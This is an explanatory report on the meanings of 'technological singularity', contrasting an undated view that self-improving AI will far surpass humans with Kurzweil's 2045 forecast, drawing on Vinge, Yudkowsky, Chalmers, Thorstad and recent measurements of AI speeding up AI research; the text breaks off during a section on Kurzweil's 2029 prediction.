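# How the small-s singularity view differs from near-future forecasts such as Kurzweil's 2045

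## Where the word "singularity" comes from and what it has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast or so far beyond human ability that life as people know it ends. Mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and company executives have used the word since the 1950s to mean different things. The best-known version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who expects the singularity in about 2045. Some people who take the general idea seriously accept neither Kurzweil's date nor his reasons for it.

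Suppose Ana and Ben both say they believe in the singularity. Ana thinks AI will one day become more intelligent than any human, then help build better AI until it is far beyond us. She has no idea when this will happen, and she accepts that a war or a deliberate ban could prevent it. Ben thinks that in about 2045 humans will merge with their machines and total intelligence will multiply enormously. He bases this on decades of exponential growth in computing power.

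Ana and Ben disagree about what will happen, when it will happen and what counts as evidence for it. The word "singularity" covers both views by an accident of its history. If people still think with unaided brains in 2060, Ben was wrong, but that doesn't count against Ana's view. If a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the most intelligent human) appears in 2150 and doesn't merge with anyone, Ana was right and Ben was still wrong. If the growth of computing power stalls next year, Ben loses the main reason for his forecast, while Ana keeps her main reason unless the stall also stops AI from ever matching people.

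### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, a memorial to his friend and colleague. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which man chose the word. The remark does not mention thinking machines, and it comes straight after von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science.

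The idea of thinking machines came from a separate source, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

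Good also had a date in mind, but the argument doesn't depend on it. It rests only on a claim about what a capable enough designer could do, not on a trend line or growth rate. Good also declined to describe what would come later, because ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected Ulam's word with Good's machines. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge made the case more fully. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that technology was about to create entities with greater than human intelligence. Those entities would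 drive progress much faster than people can, including by creating still more intelligent entities. "I think it's fair to call this event a singularity," Vinge wrote, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intelligence. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that nobody would ever properly absorb.

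Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, not all of which depend on AI: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He suspected that joining people to computers would be easier than building a mind from scratch. His singularity is broader than Ana's, which involves only AI, and could include something like Ben's.

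The 1993 paper also gives a range of years, which Vinge based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His claim doesn't depend on those years. In a 1995 *Wired* piece that Elon University keeps in a collection of old predictions, he said only that "if we ever succeed in making machines as smart as humans", it is a small leap to imagine machines smarter than any human soon afterwards. This conditional claim, which gives no year, is close to what Ana believes.

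In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained the word "singularity" with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the name has led people to assume that the idea involves a quantity going to infinity, and so to dismiss it as unphysical.

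Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, along with Vinge's paper, popularized the word. The book also offered a different kind of support for the idea, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil treats this trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable and coming soon. Vinge, in his 2005 slides, called it "not at all a sure thing".

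The event differs as well. *Technological singularity*, an archived reference article, quotes Kurzweil's forecast that there will be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". It adds that he ties 2045 to the point when computer-based intelligence significantly exceeds all human brainpower combined. So Kurzweil, like Vinge, reserves the word for a leap in intelligence, but he argues for that leap from the history of technology as a whole.

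### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 the word "singularity" had such different meanings that it annoyed some people who cared about them, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on advanced AI. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which works on the risks of such AI, Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it. The second, the event horizon school, is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing.

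| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | People expect as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide. | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can say with fair precision when AI and other inventions will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
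| Event horizon | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind from anything before it. | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so that future is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. Technology that improves intelligence closes the loop, because smarter minds are better at making minds smarter. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, on average, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress runs at the speed of transistors and reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

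Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. If technology speeds its own progress, sooner or later it will probably improve intelligence, which is what produces technology. That creates a feedback loop and speeds up change again. A world shaped by smarter minds is also likely to look strange to us. Someone can consistently hold all three core claims without naming a year.

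Yudkowsky illustrated the conflict with Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years. A forecaster might extend the curve to 2099 to predict what computers will be able to do, while also expecting smarter-than-human AI before then. The prediction is reliable only if the curve keeps its shape after AI takes over the designing.

On the strong event-horizon claim, nobody can assume that the existing curve will continue, because the forecaster is trying to outguess minds smarter than any human. The strong intelligence-explosion claim is a bigger problem for the forecast, since it implies that the curve will break upwards. People designed the chips behind the existing curve, and people think at the speed of neurons. Designers running on the chips themselves would do the same work sooner, so the doubling time would shrink. The strong explosion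 and event-horizon claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, although Yudkowsky's example doesn't cover that pair. "It will climb to the limits of physics" is a fairly definite prediction about a future that is supposed to be unpredictable on the event-horizon claim.

Dates come from only one cell of the table, the strong claim about accelerating change, which Ben needs. Ana needs only the core claim about the intelligence explosion and the expectation that the loop will continue until AI far surpasses us. She can leave open whether that takes days or decades.

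One weakness of the sorting is that it puts Kurzweil under accelerating change, which describes his evidence better than the event he predicts. Yudkowsky also called the event horizon the original meaning of the word because Vinge coined the word, but Ulam's sentence, which is about acceleration, is 25 years older than Vinge's first article. Vinge's 1993 paper contains elements of all three schools: a hardware trend to set the date, a long quotation from Good on the runaway, and a warning that our models will fail. Sandberg also noticed this, and thought that Vinge's mixing of meanings was typical of the literature.

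Sandberg lists nine meanings, although their major groupings are much the same as Yudkowsky's. Two of the others are very different from the rest. The first is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in a finite time. Few people, if any, find this plausible. The second is the inflexion point, when technological growth begins to slow down, which is almost the reverse of what most people mean by a singularity. Yudkowsky objected that the inflexion point is a definition with no argument attached, since nothing follows from it.

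Even Yudkowsky did not always keep the schools apart. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe Good's intelligence explosion and then say that later authors have called it "the Singularity", citing Vinge and Kurzweil together.

### Chalmers's three senses

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) covered the same material more briefly and ranked the uses of the word by the strength of the claim involved.

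In the loose sense, a singularity is any process in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. Ulam's sentence fits this definition, and so would much of ordinary history if the definition were read generously.

In the strict sense of "singularity", speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers showed how that could happen in theory by combining Good's intelligence explosion with a speed explosion, in which faster machines shorten the time needed to design still faster ones. Suppose each machine, starting with one slightly more intelligent than a human, takes two years as it experiences them to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Outside observers wait two years for the first successor, one year for the next, then six months, then three, so an infinite number of generations fits into four years. Chalmers acknowledged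 that physics as we know it rules this out, but added that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that stops at those limits could still go far beyond us.

Chalmers adopted the moderate sense and called it the core of the term. In this sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not a speed explosion accompanies it or anything diverges to infinity. Chalmers insisted that the two explosions are logically independent, since machines could grow steadily more intelligent at a slow pace, or become much faster without becoming more intelligent.

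### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three components: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means that some quantity grows faster and faster. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, whether it lasts hours or decades. Eden had earlier co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection in which defenders and critics answered one another. Its definition left out superintelligence on the ground that the other parts already implied it.

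Some people accept some components and reject others. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who expects acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, there is no reason to rank this step above the earlier ones that produced complex systems.

The formula fits Ana and Ben equally well because it does not say what accelerates. In Eden's own survey, the accelerating quantity is intelligence for Good, computations per second per dollar for Kurzweil, and economic growth for others. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, fixed this by leaving the quantity for each author to specify. He chose the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves, and required it to grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. He thinks the hypothesis is false and disputes those growth assumptions,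 which are more specific than anything Ana has said.

Eden also asked which of two scenarios people mean by "singularity". In one, artificial minds outstrip us and remain separate from us. Writers describing this scenario usually focus on the danger. In the other, our descendants become superintelligent by merging biology with technology, and the usual focus is on the end of disease and ageing. Eden put Kurzweil in the second group. Ana and Ben would differ on this question even if they agreed on the year.

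Researchers call the transition to superintelligence a takeoff, which is hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual. A takeoff's speed is a separate question from its date, so someone could expect a hard takeoff in the 23rd century. Vinge gave "perhaps less than 100 hours" as an illustration of a hard takeoff and counted the one Kurzweil predicted as soft. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, a hard takeoff does not require AI to improve itself, and an intelligence explosion can start slowly.

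### The word in 2026, and the label "small-s"

AISafety.info also notes that AI alignment researchers no longer use the word "singularity" much. Company heads now use it instead. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported similar remarks from other AI leaders and defined the word as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) held that the term has "a precise meaning" and used Vinge's 1993 paper to reject Altman's claim.

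The word "singularity" has never had a single agreed meaning. The singularity may well have arrived if the word means the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the making of AI, but it has not if the word means the arrival of minds beyond human understanding. People who use these different definitions could agree on every fact about current AI and still disagree about whether the singularity has arrived.

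The informal label "small-s singularity" is an attempt to distinguish one of these meanings. It has no standard definition, and no author has an established claim to having coined it. It contrasts with the capital-S Singularity of Kurzweil's book, but capitalization doesn't show which meaning a writer intends. Vinge called the event both "a singularity" and "the Singularity" in one sentence, Yudkowsky used the capital for all three schools, and Chalmers used lowercase throughout.

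This report uses "the small-s singularity view" to mean the claim that, unless something stops it, AI will exceed human intelligence and then go far beyond it by helping to build better AI. The view does not specify a year, require infinite growth or assume a general law of technological progress. The closest definition in the literature is Chalmers's moderate sense of "singularity", which refers to the event itself, while the small-s view is the belief that the event will happen if nothing prevents it.

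## What the small-s view claims and the argument for it

Ana's view, the small-s singularity view, fits in one sentence but contains several claims, and people can accept some without the others:

- AI will reach human level, meaning that it will be at least as capable as an average human across intellectual tasks.
- AI will exceed human level and become more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
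- AI that helps to design AI will go far beyond human intelligence.
- The consequences will be large.

The condition "unless something stops it" applies to every item. Someone who thinks the human brain is close to the best possible thinking machine could accept the claim about human level but not the claims that go beyond it. Someone else could expect AI to overtake us and then barely improve, because the difficulty of building better AI grows faster than the designers' ability.

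The claim about consequences isn't strictly part of the definition, but few people would care about the rest without it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, thinks much of the current disagreement about AI risk comes from disagreement about this claim. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't worried expect human-level AI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. Cotra imagines AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. People can agree completely about how intelligent this AI is, yet disagree about whether those fields would make two or a hundred years of progress, at the old human pace, in each calendar year.

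The list contains no year, no infinite quantity and no law about technology in general. If medicine and aircraft stagnated for a century while AI kept improving, that wouldn't count against Ana's view.

Leaving out the date is different from predicting a late one. Ana doesn't know when superintelligence will come, so she doesn't claim it is far off. She would still be right if it came in 2028, unlike someone who had said "not this century". People easily confuse the two positions because they often meet the undated view as a reply to Kurzweil, and "I don't accept 2045" sounds like "later than 2045".

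### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers, whose moderate sense of "singularity" comes closest to Ana's view, argued for it from three premises. He counted a system as superintelligent only if it was at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

| Premise | Claim | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be human-level AI. | "Before long", meaning within centuries |
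| Extension | Human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human. | "Soon after", meaning within decades |
| Amplification | AI more intelligent than any human will lead to superintelligence. | "Soon after", meaning within decades |

If all three are true, superintelligence will arrive within centuries, give or take an extra one, unless a defeater intervenes.

Most advocates had named dates only decades away. According to Chalmers, some were extending trends in computer hardware, while Kurzweil relied on estimates of when people could simulate a whole brain. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software, which hardware trends don't measure, and that most neuroscientists found the brain estimates too optimistic. So he allowed centuries, and called the result "conservative rather than radical".

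He meant that the claim was weaker and so easier to defend. If human-level AI arrives within decades, it also arrives within centuries, so a limit of centuries can be right when a limit of decades is wrong, but never the reverse. Chalmers wasn't estimating that AI would take centuries, and he thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100. Ana's view sets no time limit, but Chalmers kept one because a prediction with thousands of years to come true would interest nobody.

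### What counts as stopping it

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People may not want to build such AI, or may forbid it. AI that has already surpassed us might also decline to build its successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it concluded that a successor would be bad for it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though far from certain. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent such AI, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first.

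AI companies have started to discuss setting their own limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that they adopt common limits based partly on how well their models have learned to predict text. No company would cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He saw drawbacks in that measure but agreed with the aim of avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A permanent ban that worked would be a defeater, but limits that companies lift once they are ready only cause a delay, which doesn't affect a view that sets no date.

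The small-s view sets no deadline and allows for defeaters, so it would be impossible to refute if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater. Chalmers counts only what keeps people or machines from using a capacity they have. If well-funded people who want to build better AI keep trying and still stop making progress, they lacked the capacity, and the argument was wrong. Shortages are harder to classify, as Chalmers admitted, because a lack of resources might block a capacity or might show that nobody ever had it. Calling every shortage a defeater would protect the view from refutation, but leave it with little content.

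### The case for each premise

Chalmers gives two main arguments for equivalence. First, brains are machines in the sense that their parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that brains rely on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that his own argument doesn't require an ordinary computer, and that an artificial system could use the same processes. The philosopher John Searle has argued that a simulated brain might not have a mind at all. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine whose outputs look superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it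 is conscious. Another possible objection is that something non-physical, which nobody can copy, helps to run the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

The extension premise depends on how people build human-level AI. Some methods can't easily be extended to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. A perfect simulation of a brain is only as intelligent as the brain it copies. Machine learning is different, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Now that the AI industry relies on machine learning, the extension premise looks more plausible than it did in 2010. The main objection is that human intelligence is at or near a peak, but it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution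 had stopped there.

Amplification applies Good's argument to one generation of AI at a time. An AI more intelligent than its designer can design a better system than its designer could. Since the designer built the AI, that system would be better than the AI itself, and it could design a better successor in the same way. Chalmers identified the crucial assumption as a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

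If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement will never reach 22 per cent, even if the process runs forever.

For Chalmers's argument, the thesis needs to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also shows that the argument works without the word "intelligence", which some psychologists think doesn't name any single thing. It applies to any ability that people can build into a machine at a higher level than their own, if that ability also improves a system's power to create systems with more of it. Programming might be one such ability. An ability like this will explode, and so will any other ability that increases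 with it. Skill at science might increase with skill at programming, but wisdom might not, and in that case the consequences could be much narrower than people expect.

In a side remark that has turned out to matter, Chalmers said that the process could in principle start below human level. A system much less intelligent than a person overall could begin it if it were good enough at improving AI, though he doubted that such systems were likely.

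### Three borderline cases

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied to Kurzweil's book in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He accepted that superintelligent AI was compatible with known physics and might happen if humans survived long enough, but he denied that it was near, even if "near" meant before 2300.

He also denied that future AI would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. Above a certain threshold, any computer can simulate any other, although it may take longer. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes, but we could still follow its history "by playing it in extreme slow motion". This is an argument against the strong event-horizon claim that a smarter mind is absolutely unpredictable. Ana doesn't make that claim, and the argument doesn't show that the fast mind would be any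 less powerful.

Aaronson's position is close to Ana's, but his "might come to pass" is weaker than her "will, unless something stops it". Speed also complicates the comparison, because Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence. A fast mind of ordinary quality therefore wouldn't meet his definition of superintelligence, however much it got done.

Aaronson rejected Kurzweil's date, which is compatible with the small-s view, but when pressed for a guess, he also expected human-level AI to take centuries or millennia. Yudkowsky objected in a comment under Aaronson's post that this confuses ignorance with knowledge. The timing of research breakthroughs is very hard to predict, so not knowing how to build AI is little evidence of how far away it is. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away,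 and still did when they were five years away. Ana agrees with Yudkowsky on this point.

*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) is a conversation about whether the singularity would be a wall that nobody could see past or a "surge". More, a philosopher and early advocate of transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome human limits, expected a surge. He thought accelerating progress would transform the human condition "rapidly but not discontinuously", without the rate of change coming anywhere near infinity. People could be at different stages of the change at the same time.

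Kurzweil was happy with the more moderate-sounding idea of a surge rather than a wall. He replied that a wall would imply infinite change, whereas exponential growth looks like a surge, and that his laws of technological evolution implied at least a surge by the middle of the century. The small-s view leaves the speed of the transition open, so a smooth transition does not distinguish it from Kurzweil's view.

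More and Kurzweil disagreed about whether anything could stop the surge. According to More, biological warfare or a cultural revolt against change might stop it. Kurzweil thought halting progress was essentially impossible, and compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. More agrees with Ana here, but he thought superintelligence would more probably come from computer networks and from people closely joined to their machines than from a single self-improving AI. If AI does little of the work of designing its successors, the result is a surge but not the event Ana expects.

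People who hold the weakest version believe only that machines will exceed humans. They accept equivalence and extension but reject amplification. The 22 per cent ceiling is an example, in which a machine is somewhat more intelligent than the best human but there is no prospect of anything much better. This falls outside the small-s view, which requires AI to go far beyond us. Such a machine could still change the world, because companies could copy it and run it much faster than a brain. Chalmers noted that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. People who hold the weakest version may therefore expect as much upheaval as Ana does but disagree with her about the mechanism.

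### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the claim that sustained acceleration will leave us orders of magnitude behind. He thinks this claim is extraordinary and that its defenders should provide extraordinary evidence for it.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added people and money as its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that handing the research to AI doesn't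 avoid the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

Bottlenecks are another worry. If a process consists of ten equally long steps and nine become instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster. AI research depends on mines, chip factories and power stations as well as ideas, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits are a further constraint, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

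Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The best chip of 1972 had 3,500 transistors, and the best of 2022 had 114 billion. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and few people would say they did. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance.

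Chalmers briefly defends the proportionality thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

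That criticism succeeds, because the Turing example is far too weak to support the thesis. But a weak argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, and some of Thorstad's evidence is less damaging to Ana than it first appears.

### Harder ideas against faster researchers

The pond analogy assumes that the fisherman's skill stays fixed as the fish get harder to catch. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement also makes the system better at finding the next one, so the outcome depends on whether the system's ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

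Suppose that AI does all of a company's AI research on a fixed set of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research. If the next doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold, and the time they take depends on how quickly the work gets harder:

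| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Pace | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | Each doubling comes sooner | 3.8 years |
| 2 times as much | Doublings stay a year apart | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | Each doubling takes longer | 113 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, so Thorstad's observation is correct, but it doesn't settle whether progress accelerates. His figures for computer chips actually favour acceleration. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before.

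Chips aren't AI software, though, so the history of chips doesn't by itself show which row is right for AI. The calculation also leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and better ideas don't give them more chips for training. Including experiments would move the answer towards the slower rows.

Even the bottom row is consistent with Ana's view. Progress slows down and there is no explosion in Thorstad's sense, but software still improves a thousandfold in 113 years, which is well within Chalmers's "centuries". The small-s view needs no particular rate of growth. Improvements that shrink towards a ceiling close to human level would refute it, as in the 22 per cent example. A bottleneck that limited progress to ten times the old speed would rule out the wilder scenarios but not the small-s view, because a field that makes ten years of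 progress every year can still advance a long way.

The argument about transistors is the hardest to answer, because it depends on how intelligence is measured. In chess, for example, every extra 400 Elo rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, so whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially depends on whether they are measured by rating or by odds. Chalmers himself had noted that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it doesn't, and he restricted his argument to measures that fit our ordinary sense of "much more intelligent".

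Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially. METR has since supplied a candidate, which is the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's result for the later Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, which is 240 times as long and near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

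That meets the challenge as Thorstad stated it. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 240 times as intelligent as Opus 3, and it is hard to say what that would mean. But if AI can do increasingly long AI research tasks, the amplification premise might hold even if no one finds a good scale for intelligence.

### AI doing AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered a way to track the share of AI research and development that AI already does. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

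The rise is steep, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised what Claude led. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. By Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks, if 26 per cent of a project became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if it leads the easy parts.

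Another Anthropic experiment bears on how hard those parts are. The company took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web, Claude's choice was at least as good as the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and 64 per cent by April 2026. Choosing the next experiment is closer to what Chalmers meant by the capacity to design intelligent systems than writing code to someone else's plan is.

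Neither result shows that AI research is going faster. METR investigated this directly for eleven weeks, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. As Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

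The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The tasks mostly had clear right answers, unlike much of real research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check it. The report also discloses that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

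The attribution to AI matters more than the doubling itself, because AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that scores on its general index of AI capabilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced a new technique, models that reason at length before they answer. METR's doubling doesn't include that acceleration, since METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its comparison period, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the earlier acceleration was nearly as large, so a doubling on its own would be weak evidence that AI is improving AI. Ana's case depends on METR's judgement about the cause, which is METR's least certain finding.

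If that judgement is right, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that AI speeds up only the research, without adding chips or data, and that research has steep diminishing returns. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive, and thought that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that. But Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. On both estimates, much of the gain in researchers' speed does not carry over to overall progress, as Thorstad would expect, but on Redwood Research's, enough does to make the feedback strong.

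This confirms part of the amplification premise. AI now helps to improve AI, probably enough to change the pace of progress, and it began doing so before anyone had shown that it was more intelligent than every human. Chalmers suggested in passing, with some doubt, that a system below that level could start the process, and this seems to be roughly what is happening.

The rest of the premise concerns many rounds, but METR measured only one stretch of one company's progress. A loop that doubles the pace once and then fades would have produced the same result in October 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but that condition is the proportionality thesis again. METR looked for signs of fading, and Mowshowitz reports that it found no bottlenecks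 or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He also reports that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example, that good returns at one point on a curve are weak evidence about distant points, applies here too. This point is much more recent, though, and METR measured it instead of picking an anecdote.

Repeating the measurement for several generations of models would give better evidence, because it would show whether each generation speeds up work on the next by at least as much as the one before it did. This may be difficult, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

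## What Kurzweil has predicted and how he arrives at 2045

Kurzweil expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to come in about 2045.

Kurzweil expects computers to have human-level intelligence by 2029. He reserves 2045 for the Singularity, when he expects humans to multiply their own intelligence by merging with computers. The two dates are easy to confuse. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, which quotes him, explains the singularity as the time when technology leads to "machines smarter than human beings", but on his timetable such machines will have existed for a decade or more before the Singularity.

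### Human-level AI by 2029

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) traces his interest in forecasting to his work as an inventor in the 1970s. He had concluded that most inventions fail because they reach the market at the wrong time, not because engineers can't make them work. So he began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving. His first book, written in the 1980s, ended by predicting that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the 21st century.

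In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil narrowed this half-century to a deadline, predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people, and the computer passes if they can't tell which is which. Kurzweil wrote "by the end of the 2020s" in the 2005 book and kept to 2029 in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), 25 years after he first published the date. In 1999, many observers thought no computer would ever pass.

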